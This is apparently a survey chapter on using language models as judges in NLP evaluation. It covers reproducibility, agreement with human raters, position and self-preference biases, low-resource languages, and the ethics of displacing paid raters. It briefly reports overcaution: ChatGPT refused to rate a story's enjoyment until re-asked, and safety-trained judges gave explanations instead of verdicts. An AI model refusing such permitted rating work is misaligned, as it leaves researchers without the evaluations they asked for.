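The judges' scores did not resolve the conflict between the original human evaluation of Reif and colleagues' rewritten sentences and its repeat. They correlated better with the original scores (0.70) than with the repeat's (0.33), but were closer in size to the repeat's (a CV* of 16.13, against 34.17 for the original). The judges ranked 10 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order as the original, and nine in the same order as the repeat. They gave the paraphrasing system, which the original raters had ranked first and the new raters last, a score roughly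 halfway between the two human scores. Belz and colleagues suggest that both human studies may be inaccurate.

They also stress that a dissenting repeat may have been done carefully but with an unusual group of raters. The judges' agreement does not independently confirm that the other side is right, because models may share errors. Yang, Hou and Yang found that even panels of different models were less accurate than they would have been with independent errors. When they asked one small model five times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. A panel can therefore help researchers decide which human evaluation to re-examine, but its verdict does not prove that the evaluation was wrong.

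### Open-weight and closed judges

An open-weight judge is the best protection against withdrawal and hidden changes, especially if the team publishes the hash of the model files. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) object that most benchmarks that use language-model judges rely by default on closed ones, which providers can update silently or retire. They offer software that runs four common benchmarks with any judge the user chooses and saves the settings, software versions and individual verdicts.

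Lushtaku and colleagues also tested whether open models are worse judges than closed ones. They compared models' verdicts with the preferences of people who had used pairs of chatbots. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B and the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash both reached a kappa of 0.17, and Gemma cost about half as much, at $0.25 per 1,000 judgements. A kappa of 0.17 is very low, but the chatbots were closely matched, which makes agreement difficult. The researchers reached only 0.2 when they judged 200 examples themselves. They describe the models as outperforming this figure, although the highest kappa they list for a model is 0.17. The closed models in this test were small and cheap, so the results don't show that open models can match the best closed ones.

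Storing a model does not guarantee identical scores. Huidrom and Belz compressed their models to fit on a single graphics card, so another team would need the same compressed versions. Hardware and software can also affect the calculations. A team that runs a stored model can record these conditions for others to recreate, whereas a closed provider controls them in ways researchers cannot see.

Even when the model is gone, published prompts and logs let readers recalculate the results, count unreadable answers and put the same questions to another judge. Published records are useful for human evaluation too. The original ratings of the fact-check explanations survive, but the program that turned them into system scores is lost, and the teams that tried to rebuild it got slightly different numbers.

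Missing logs can make an automated result impossible to interpret. Yang, Hou and Yang let pairs of judges debate their verdicts and saw accuracy rise by as much as 32 percentage points after the first round. But their program counted every unreadable first answer as a vote for option A and did not save the models' replies. As they acknowledge, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. The ReproNLP checks have a similar weakness, because Belz and colleagues assigned a random answer whenever they could not extract one from a model's reply.

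With complete logs and downloadable weights, readers can repeat the calculation that produced a score, but they usually cannot see what data the developer trained the model on, or whether that data included the test texts. Sunkavalli tried to find out by giving the models the first 150 words of an essay and checking whether they could continue it. No model appeared to have memorised the essays, but Sunkavalli calls the test weak.

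## Whether language-model judges measure what human raters measure

Scores that reproduce exactly may still have little to do with quality. A large 2024 comparison of judges with human raters gives a baseline for how well the two agree.

### A baseline from 2024

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets that people had already labelled or scored. The researchers gave 11 models the same texts and, where possible, the raters' original instructions. They measured the models' agreement with the raters using Cohen's kappa for labels, such as "toxic", and Spearman's correlation for scores.

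GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 and correlation of 0.50, but its results varied widely. Its kappa was 0.84 on one set of answers to instructions but −0.24, worse than chance, on a set of safety labels for chatbot conversations.

Agreement between models and human raters was among the lowest for toxicity and safety. Models sometimes gave explanations instead of verdicts, especially on medical questions, and Bavaresco and colleagues suspect that safety training may be one reason. They replaced unusable answers with random ones, which lowers agreement. No model was best at judging every quality. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on grammatical acceptability and verbosity, while two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency.

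Every model's scores correlated more closely with non-experts' scores than with experts'. Every model also agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text, which is a problem for NLP researchers, who mostly need to judge machine-written text. The datasets also differed in other ways, such as the task, so the raters' expertise and who wrote the text may not be the causes of these differences.

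In the 2024 version of their paper, Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that models were "not yet ready to systematically replace human judges in NLP". In the version published at a conference in 2025, they wrote instead that models are reliable on some tasks and that researchers should validate them against human judgements before using them. The new wording implies that researchers should decide task by task whether to replace human raters. All 11 models they tested are now old, and much stronger ones have appeared.

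### What newer models do better

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including GPT-4o and much newer models. One of its tests, MT-Bench, has 2,391 comparisons in which experts chose the better of two chatbot answers. Another, JudgeBench, has 350 items labeled by objective correctness instead of taste. The table shows kappa for five of the judges.

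| Judge | Released | MT-Bench (people's preferences) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The newer models are far better at recognising a correct answer, but hardly better at predicting which answer people prefer. So the age of the models in JUDGE-BENCH may matter a great deal for factual tasks but much less for preferences. Disagreement among human raters also limits how well any judge can match them, and the best models may be close to that limit on MT-Bench.

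Norman and colleagues stress that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts in 85% of the comparisons that the experts didn't call a tie, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. This correction probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The kappa figure seems to include ties, so judges may have had particular trouble with them.

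A judge's good result on one test is also a poor predictor of its result on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

The two small judges in Tiwari's study gave nearly the same scores when they repeated a rating, but their scores correlated with human ratings much more closely on some kinds of question than on others. Their correlations with the nine raters were 0.59 and 0.68 for factual knowledge, but only 0.16 and 0.13 for writing and 0.08 and 0.13 for reasoning. These figures are rough because each category had only 60 answers, all written by a very weak model. Both judges were too generous, by an average of 23 and 10 points out of 100. They also correlated more closely with each other (0.53) than either did with people, so agreement between them would not have been good evidence that they matched human ratings.

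In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and models have trouble with the same texts. They had 17 open-weight models, with up to 14 billion parameters, score the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, then estimated each summary's quality after adjusting for how strict each rater was. The models' estimates correlated with the human ones at 0.37. When Cong and colleagues kept only models with at least 7 billion parameters and only the three expert raters, the correlation rose to 0.69. Agreement was higher with experts alone than with experts and crowd workers together, the reverse of the pattern in JUDGE-BENCH.

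Cong and colleagues counted a rating as hard if the scores strayed far from what their statistical model predicted. Difficulty for people was almost unrelated to difficulty for language models (a correlation of 0.09). Models had more trouble than people with consistency, meaning whether a summary matches its source: 75% of those ratings were hard for models and 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for models and 57% for people. A team therefore cannot assume that a language-model judge will be reliable wherever its human raters find the task easy.

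### Edits that should change the verdict

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* proposes testing judges with edited texts and applies the test to seven judges that assess whether scientific claims go beyond the evidence.

Some edits changed only the formatting, word order or level of formality. Others made a claim broader, for example by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins, or more certain, for example by deleting "may". Three annotators, who did not know which sentence had been edited, judged whether each edit changed the sentence's claim. The researchers kept an edit only if the majority judgment matched its intended effect.

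Each judge graded the sentences, and the researchers converted the grades into verdicts using a cut-off at which every judge's verdicts stayed the same after at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, the verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9% of relevant ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the relevant edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9%. The judges detected 45% of changes such as "some" to "all", but only 21% of deleted hedges.

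These judges would have scored very well on a test of stability alone. However, all seven are small or inexpensive models, so the strongest models may do better. A judge may also have detected a change without treating it as large enough to alter the grade.

### Order, length and self-preference

Many judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should have chosen the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points from half, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points and the small Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points. Qwen's verdicts were nearly identical when the test was repeated, so checking its consistency would not have revealed the bias. The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from half in this test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong bias when the model compared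 news summaries. Its preference depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and it favoured the second position in 794 of these and the first in one. GPT-4o-mini also usually favoured the second position there, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first on 21 of 29 questions. A bias measured on one task therefore cannot be used to correct a model's verdicts on another. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements needed.

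Early LLM judges often preferred longer answers regardless of quality, but this bias now seems much weaker. For all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, though they used only one prompt for this test. Length can also distort the tests used to check judges. The makers of RewardBench, a set of paired answers, tried to stop preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, they overcorrected, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

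Judges may also favour their own output, although this is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may in fact be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than other judges ranked the same answer. Showing the judges which model had written each answer made the effect about 8% smaller, so hiding the names is not a remedy. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it cannot detect the mistake, and proposes checking whether it would choose an equally capable model's wrong answer just as often. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, to remove differences in style. The preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had made each selection.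 But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whoever had made it. Style may therefore explain part of the bias, but probably not all of it, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that on programming tasks the bias remained among texts whose wording was equally familiar to the judge.

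### Languages with little data

Researchers know much less about judges in languages other than English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* surveys NLP papers up to November 2025. Of 650 that mentioned LLM judges, only 33 used one in a multilingual setting or for a low-resource language (a language with little data for training models). In 23 of the 33, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. Two papers tested only the judge's consistency, and eight had no check. Three of those eight used judges on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá.

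Even when researchers checked a judge, they sometimes chose the language where it was least likely to fail. One team built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human raters only in English. None of the 33 papers covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

The few direct tests give reason for caution. The survey describes a study in which Fu and Liu measured judges' consistency across 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two sets of labels, was about 0.3, and consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem. Watts and colleagues found that judges' scores agreed less with human scores in Bengali and Odia.

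Studies also differ on the direction of the error. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that several studies found judges give lower scores to text in low-resource languages. But Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when people disagreed, especially in low-resource languages. Both findings could be true, because a judge might score Odia text lower than English text but still higher than Odia speakers would. Only ratings from Odia speakers could show this, and researchers find those hardest to collect.

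### When the raters disagree

Low agreement between a language-model judge and human raters is harder to interpret when the raters also disagree with one another. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court reasons through such cases in four steps, including deciding whether the state acted lawfully. Three senior law students compared GPT-5.4's assessments with the court's and scored how thoroughly GPT-5.4 covered each step, from 1 to 5. Three language-model judges did the same.

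The judges agreed with one another more closely than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. But their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people. On how concise the assessments were, however, the judges agreed with one another no more closely than the students did, with an alpha of 0.08 against 0.11. The judges and students ranked the study's three prompts in the same order, so either group's ratings would have led to the same choice of prompt.

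The low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the students were careless. Their thoroughness scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the narrow range of scores, nearly all of which were high. A narrow range also tends to lower the correlation between judges and students, so if it explains the students' low agreement with each other, it must also partly explain the judges' low correlation with them.

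A standard formula from test theory gives a rough idea of how much. If one rater's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Even a perfect judge's correlation with that average should not exceed the square root of this number. If alpha stands in for the reliability of one student, the calculation is:

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

√0.23 ≈ 0.48

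By this estimate, a perfect judge would have reached only about 0.48. Against that limit, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is fairly good, but Claude's 0.16 is still poor. The true limit may be higher, because alpha also falls when one rater is consistently stricter than the others, which doesn't affect how their average ranks the texts. In JUDGE-BENCH, the raters of one set of news summaries had an alpha of only 0.11, yet GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59.

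Low agreement between a judge and human raters most clearly suggests a problem with the judge when the raters agree closely with one another. For Tiwari's nine raters, the same formula gives a correlation limit above 0.99, so noise in the human ratings cannot explain the judges' weak correlations with them. Low agreement suggests a problem with the raters when they are careless or when the evidence supports the judge, as it often did in the TREC study of source support.

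An unstable judge can also cause low agreement. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) propose testing a judge with trivial changes to its prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, before comparing it with human raters. They also estimate how much of the variation in its scores reflects real differences in quality, and treat a share below 0.7 as a sign that the model is incapable of judging.

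Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that such a figure also depends on the texts. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. A common reliability coefficient was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's actual error rate of 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. This coefficient measures how consistently the ten points rank the answers, not agreement between raters, but agreement statistics such as alpha depend similarly on how much the texts differ. Even careful raters may get a low alpha on 100 summaries that are almost equally good.

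Human raters sometimes disagree because the question they were asked is unclear. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, some edits added a phrase that described a thing more precisely. One annotator decided in 32 of 46 cases that this changed what the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never did. That annotator agreed closely with the others about most other edits, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The instructions did not cover these edits, and the researchers excluded them. A language-model judge that disagreed with the majority about them would not have been wrong, because the researchers had not decided what the right answer was.

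Clearer instructions can resolve such cases, as they did for one of the political science studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, but they cannot resolve differences of taste. If half of a story's readers love it and half find it dull, a judge that matches their average score has not captured how any of them responded. Researchers would do better to report the spread of opinion and test whether a judge can predict it.

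### What predicts human votes

People may also agree with one another for poor reasons. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tests how well a simple program can predict preferences using only surface features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and formatting. On 2,575 pairs from MT-Bench, the program predicted 67.4% of the human votes, compared with 50% for guessing.

The program did worse on RewardBench, at 62.4%, although the researchers had expected it to do better there. RewardBench's labels depend on how someone built each pair of answers, and the researchers thought surface features would be more useful for predicting such labels than labels from people who had read and compared the answers. They offer two explanations but cannot distinguish between them. Their theory of how surface cues get into datasets may be incomplete, or people's preferences may largely be preferences about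 length. The cues may also reflect quality, since a careful answer may be longer and better organised than a careless one.

The result weakens the usual argument for LLM judges. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested matched between 79% and 85% of MT-Bench votes when ties were excluded, so they probably responded to more than surface features. But a program with no understanding of language can achieve much of the same agreement, so a judge could match people fairly well by favoring the long, tidy answers that people also prefer.

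It also weakens the argument for treating human votes as the standard, and gives some empirical support to the doubts that Chehbouni and colleagues raised on theoretical grounds. If formatting swayed a voter, a judge that disagreed with the vote may have been right. Agreement is better evidence when surface features are a poor guide to which answer is better. In RM-Bench, another set of paired answers, the style of both the better and the worse answers varies by design, and the program was right only 54.7% of the time.

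## What replacement would do to the people who rate

Even an LLM judge that measured quality perfectly would affect the people whose work it took over. Both founding papers on LLM judges have an ethics statement about this. Chiang and Lee ask whether it is ethical to replace human evaluation and accept that some readers may find the idea "unsettling". They say they don't intend to replace it and want to offer an alternative that makes research more reproducible. Ostheimer and colleagues also use the word "unsettling" and give nearly the same answer.

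But other researchers can use the method in ways Chiang and Lee did not intend. Chiang and Lee also write that their idea could transform NLP, and they encourage others to consider it. Other researchers have the same reasons to save time and money. Chiang and Lee recommend using judges together with raters, but Yang and colleagues counted 246 papers that used a judge and no raters.

Ostheimer and colleagues' denial is more convincing because they propose replacing other automatic metrics, and a team that switches from BLEU to a language model doesn't put anyone out of work.

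In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 proposals for using AI models in place of human participants, made up of 13 papers and three commercial products. They classed ten as in favour of substitution, five as mixed and one as critical. They counted Chiang and Lee's paper among the ten in favour, despite its disclaimer. That choice is debatable, because the group was meant for sources with few or no reservations and Chiang and Lee list several. Still, it shows that readers may take a paper as a case for replacement even when its authors say otherwise.

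### Lost paid work

Academic studies usually hire a few people for a short time. The three teachers who rated Chiang and Lee's 400 stories earned about US$840 between them. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a survey of 160 people in the United States who label data and rate text for AI companies. They reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Paying one such worker for a year would take about 27 studies like Chiang and Lee's.

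Hiring raters for the 246 papers that had none, at $840 per paper, would have cost about nine years' pay for one full-time rater. This estimate is very rough, because budgets vary and the papers come from only four conferences. But even if the true figure were several times higher, replacing raters in academic NLP would eliminate few full-time jobs.

Companies employ far more raters, often through contractors, and use their work to both train and evaluate models. According to The Nation (2025), the contractor GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters for Google. Later in 2025, Google laid off more than 200 contractors working on its AI products, most of them at GlobalLogic (Tom's Hardware, *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*). Raters in GlobalLogic's "super rater" programme needed a master's degree or a PhD.

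It is unclear whether these people lost their jobs to automation. Google was reportedly developing a model to rate AI answers, and some workers feared that they were training their own replacement, but there is no evidence that the model was ready. Some workers heard that their project was winding down. Others believed they lost their jobs because they had complained about pay and conditions, and two complained to the US labour board. The dispute had begun months earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that GlobalLogic introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after a team leader circulated a union survey about pay and benefits. GlobalLogic fired him the same month.

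Around the time of the Google layoffs, Elon Musk's xAI cut more than 500 data annotators, about a third of the team, in what it presented as a move towards more specialised trainers. Later reports also describe demand for specialists. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. According to *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026), the people who train AI models now include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

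The leading AI companies still use human raters. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document showing that some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. None of these reports establishes whether the total number of rating jobs is rising or falling. A shift towards specialists would do little to help crowd workers without a specialism, and the Google raters' degrees did not protect them.

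Academic researchers have long hired crowd workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Krista Pawloski, who began working there in 2008, writes about the platform's end in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times. The closure alone does not show that language models took over the work, because a company can close a platform for many reasons.

Many rating jobs are bad. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes the labelling behind chatbots and self-driving cars. In the union's survey, a quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for time without tasks. About 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Workers with grievances may have been more likely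 to respond, so actual conditions may be somewhat better.

If automation ended such piecework, workers who already need food assistance would lose that income and be worse off, unless a better job were available. The union also found that workers valued the flexibility of the work. The GlobalLogic raters who organised asked for better pay, not for an end to rating.

### Raters who use language models

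Some raters secretly use a language model to do their work. Cox found that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI while helping to improve OpenAI's models. One contractor said that people did it "all the time" and that many of the thousands in one group had been caught. Another, who was fired for it, said they "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work. A third, who had worked for several AI companies, sometimes chose between answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose.

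Cox spoke to only four contractors, and their work was for AI companies, so these accounts don't show how common the practice is in academic studies. It would be especially damaging there, because a team would be paying for people's opinions and getting a model's. If the team then used those ratings to validate an LLM judge, the judge would appear to agree with people more than it did, because some of the agreement would be between two models.

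This kind of cheating is also hard to detect. The instructions for people who review OpenAI contractors' work forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and work finished suspiciously fast. A score from 1 to 5 contains no wording or punctuation, so a researcher who collects only scores could check little besides speed.

These accounts weaken the case for hiring anonymous, badly paid raters more than the case for human evaluation in general. Better pay and closer contact might help but probably would not end the problem. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, says it hires experts for their judgement, and it still has to remove some for using AI.

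### A say for the people whose language is judged

Agnew and colleagues separate the objections that better models could answer from those they could not. One objection of the first kind is that models tend to invent facts. Another is that research shows they reflect the opinions of liberal, educated and well-paid people better than those of older, religious or widowed people. The second kind concerns three values that Agnew and colleagues consider essential to work with human participants. Representation means that researchers understand participants' interests and respond to them. Inclusion means that participants have some power over the project. Understanding concerns what researchers learn from the people they study.

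On this view, even a perfectly accurate judge would exclude people. If a model could predict exactly which sentences Odia speakers would find insulting, those speakers would still have no chance to refuse the task, object to the question or change the project. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing people with models transfers these powers to the developers.

However, raters often have little power to lose. Ziems and colleagues point out that managers and clients usually decide which values annotators should apply. A rater who can only choose a number cannot say that the scale leaves out what matters. Many studies also have too few raters to represent any group. Agnew and colleagues themselves warn that people can take part in a project without having a say in it. Raters therefore lose the most power when researchers would otherwise have recruited them from the community concerned and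 listened to them. Communities that speak low-resource languages have another reason for concern, because model judges tend to be less reliable in those languages.

Raters can tell outsiders what they see, which is the one power they have that does not depend on the researchers' goodwill. Agnew and colleagues note that a language model will not report unethical work to regulators or the press. Cox used internal documents and an interview with someone on the project to reveal that hundreds of contractors were reading and rating real users' ChatGPT conversations, some of which contained personal information. He later interviewed contractors who spoke to him even though they were not allowed to talk to the press. If OpenAI had used only LLM judges, there would have been no contractors for him to interview.

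The opposite argument, that models can increase diversity by simulating groups researchers seldom reach, appears in eight of the 16 proposals in the review. Agnew and colleagues reply that this treats a long history of exclusion as a shortage of data. A simulated group cannot correct the researchers when the simulation is wrong. Their reply is persuasive when a simulation replaces recruiting people, but less so when researchers use one to find problems before recruiting.

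Representation can also conflict with reproducibility. A model learns attitudes from text written before its training ended, and Agnew and colleagues warn of "value lock-in" when attitudes later change. Newer models are less out of date, but a team that wants repeatable scores has a reason to keep the old one. If it stores an open-weight judge for ten years, it can repeat its evaluation exactly, but the judge will still apply ten-year-old assumptions about which words are offensive.

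*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) also rejects replacing people in behavioural research, but accepts that models can complement human participants by simulating language. Agnew and colleagues are open to a compromise too. They write that participants might want to give up their role, but researchers should ask them. Participants could also help set a project's aims, then check whether the model that stands in for them reflects their views.

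### What researchers learn from raters

To explain why understanding matters, Agnew and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks people to compare two website designs and record their preference on a scale from 1 to 7. An alien enters the laboratory, nudges the mouse and records a 2. The researcher cannot count this as a vote for the first design, because nothing shows that the alien has preferences or meant anything by the movement. When a person records a 2, the researcher can assume that they mean roughly what the researcher would mean by it. Agnew and colleagues argue that this assumption is much weaker for a language model, even one trained on human writing.

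One reply is that a language-model judge can be useful without having preferences, just as a thermometer can be useful without feeling warm. But researchers still need people whose answers they understand in order to check the judge.

Chiang and Lee's experiment is an example of what researchers can learn this way. They showed the teachers ChatGPT's ratings and explanations for four stories without telling them that an AI model had produced the ratings and explanations. The teachers mostly agreed with ChatGPT, but one rejected a grammar score because it counted punctuation mistakes as grammatical errors, which she did not. Her objection revealed that the instructions had never defined grammaticality.

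ChatGPT sometimes refused to rate how enjoyable a story was, on the grounds that it could not experience enjoyment. Chiang and Lee repeated the question until it gave a number. If a teacher had said she could not answer, they would presumably have wanted to know why.

Chiang and Lee write that they greatly enjoyed discussing the experiment with the teachers. Researchers often have no such contact with crowd workers, so a team that replaces crowd workers loses less of the understanding that comes from these discussions. The loss is greatest in small studies where researchers interview their raters, which are also the studies where a language-model judge saves the least money.

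### Consent and credit for past ratings

Researchers need human ratings to test a judge, and developers use them to train one. Ostheimer and colleagues tested their judges against ratings that Mir and colleagues published in 2019, and they refer readers to that paper for how the ratings were collected. Nobody was proposing LLM judges in 2019, so the raters could hardly have agreed to help test a replacement for themselves. Chiang and Lee truthfully told the teachers who served as their raters that the ratings would be used to assess AI models, but this did not make clear that one of the models might take over the teachers' role.

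Developers trained both text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT on human feedback, so earlier raters helped make these models usable as judges. Ziems and colleagues describe the contributions of data workers as undervalued and poorly protected. They count among these workers the people who wrote the web pages in the training data, many of whom do not know that developers used their writing. In the union's survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

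A developer that paid for ratings could reasonably claim the right to use them as it likes if the raters knew what they were selling. But a rater paid for an hour's work might have asked for more, or refused, if they had known the ratings would train a permanent substitute. Researchers can solve this for new studies by explaining the possible uses before people agree to take part, but this is much harder for old datasets, whose raters may be impossible to trace. Giving credit is simpler, since researchers can at least report who produced the ratings they rely on and under what conditions.

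### Harmful text and small budgets

The strongest ethical argument for replacement is that it spares people from reading disturbing material. Agnew and colleagues found some version of this argument in six of the 16 proposals they reviewed, and they accept that the technical weaknesses of current models do not refute it. Ziems and colleagues note that safety workers often read toxic or disturbing text for long periods, which may affect their mental health. In the union's survey, only 23% of workers had health insurance from their employer.

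Replacement would reduce the amount of abusive material that raters read, but would not eliminate it. If a team has 10,000 abusive messages to classify and people check a judge's labels on only 500, they read 95% less of the material. People still need to check some labels because toxicity and safety were among the qualities on which judges agreed least with raters in Bavaresco and colleagues' tests. The remaining work may also be worse per message if the team sends people only the messages that are hard for the judge to classify.

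Safety training can interfere with rating. Chiang and Lee warn that a model may refuse to rate text that breaks its provider's rules. They also found that ChatGPT tended to give violent or impolite stories low scores for enjoyment, though horror readers might rate some of them higher.

LLM judges could also help research groups that can't afford raters. Agnew and colleagues accept that cheaper data would be especially useful outside corporate laboratories. But judges also cost money, particularly for a group that runs its own. Ostheimer and colleagues needed several graphics cards for several hours to run the largest open-weight models, whereas an ordinary computer can calculate BLEU in seconds. To limit costs, they tested only one kind of style transfer and gave the models no worked examples. A group without money for raters will also struggle to check whether its judge works, so it may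 not be able to trust the results.

### If every displaced rater received compensation

Compensation could replace lost wages and pay raters for past ratings used in training, though it might not replace the flexibility that some workers value. It would not amount to consent, because a rater may already have helped build a substitute that they would have refused to work on.

It also would not restore raters' ability to object to a question or report misconduct, or replace what researchers learn from talking to raters. How much this matters depends on the task. A person who checks dates in a summary has little reason to want a say in what counts as a correct date. But when a judge decides whether a dialect sounds uneducated or a joke is offensive, the dialect's speakers and the people the joke is about have a claim to be heard, whether or not they were ever paid raters. Researchers could meet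 that claim by having them help write the criteria and review the judge's decisions, even if a model did most of the scoring.

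## When a model may stand in for a human rater

Some researchers favour having a judge do most of the scoring while people rate only a sample. A team can use the human ratings to test whether the judge is good enough to replace a rater and, if it is, then rely on the judge. Or it can keep the human ratings in the final result and use them to correct the judge's scores.

### A test for replacing a rater

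Studies that compare a judge with human raters usually report a correlation or a kappa, but researchers haven't agreed on how high the figure must be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. Under this test, a judge can replace a rater if it agrees with the other raters about as well as that rater does. The test needs at least three raters and a random sample of perhaps 50 to 100 texts.

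1. Leave out Anna.
2. For each text, work out what share of the remaining raters gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as Anna. For numerical scores, use the distance from the other raters' scores instead.
3. Calculate *ρ*ᶠ, the share of texts on which the judge did at least as well as Anna, and *ρ*ʰ, the share on which Anna did at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
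4. Test whether *ρ*ᶠ is significantly greater than *ρ*ʰ − *ε*. The margin *ε* is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. If the result is significant, the judge beats Anna.
5. Do the same for Ben and Carla, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

If the judge is closer to Ben and Carla on two of 50 texts, Anna is closer on three, and they tie on 45, then *ρ*ᶠ is 47/50, or 0.94, and *ρ*ʰ is 48/50, or 0.96. Anna does slightly better, but with a margin of 0.15 the judge still beats her (*p* ≈ 0.003), because beating a rater in this test means not being much worse.

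The result depends heavily on the margin. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, nearly every model passed on every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, so a judge may fall further behind experts than behind crowd workers. This makes sense if the aim is to save money, but researchers often hire experts because mistakes would be serious. A team should at least choose its margin before it sees the results.

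Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench, the set of paired chatbot answers. A model could pass on a whole dataset and still fail on particular qualities. When judging replies that offered emotional support to queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the ten qualities, many of which required more emotional intelligence.

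A judge can also pass the test without telling good texts from bad. The SummEval raters gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model also usually gave the top score, and it passed the test for consistency even though the correlation between its scores and the raters' across the whole dataset was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

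### What a test on 50 examples proves

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) used the test in research on the inner workings of language models. The paper presented a method for describing what single neurons in a model respond to. One Gemini model judged which of five descriptions best explained a neuron's response to a text, and another judged which of two methods had described a neuron better. Three NLP graduate students labelled 50 examples of each task, and the test used a margin of 0.15.

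On the first task, the judge did at least as well as a student on an average of 89% of examples, and a student did at least as well as the judge on 81%. The judge beat two of the three students. On the second task, the shares were 89.7% and 88.5%, and the judge beat all three. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that the judges "can reliably substitute for human annotation" in these tasks.

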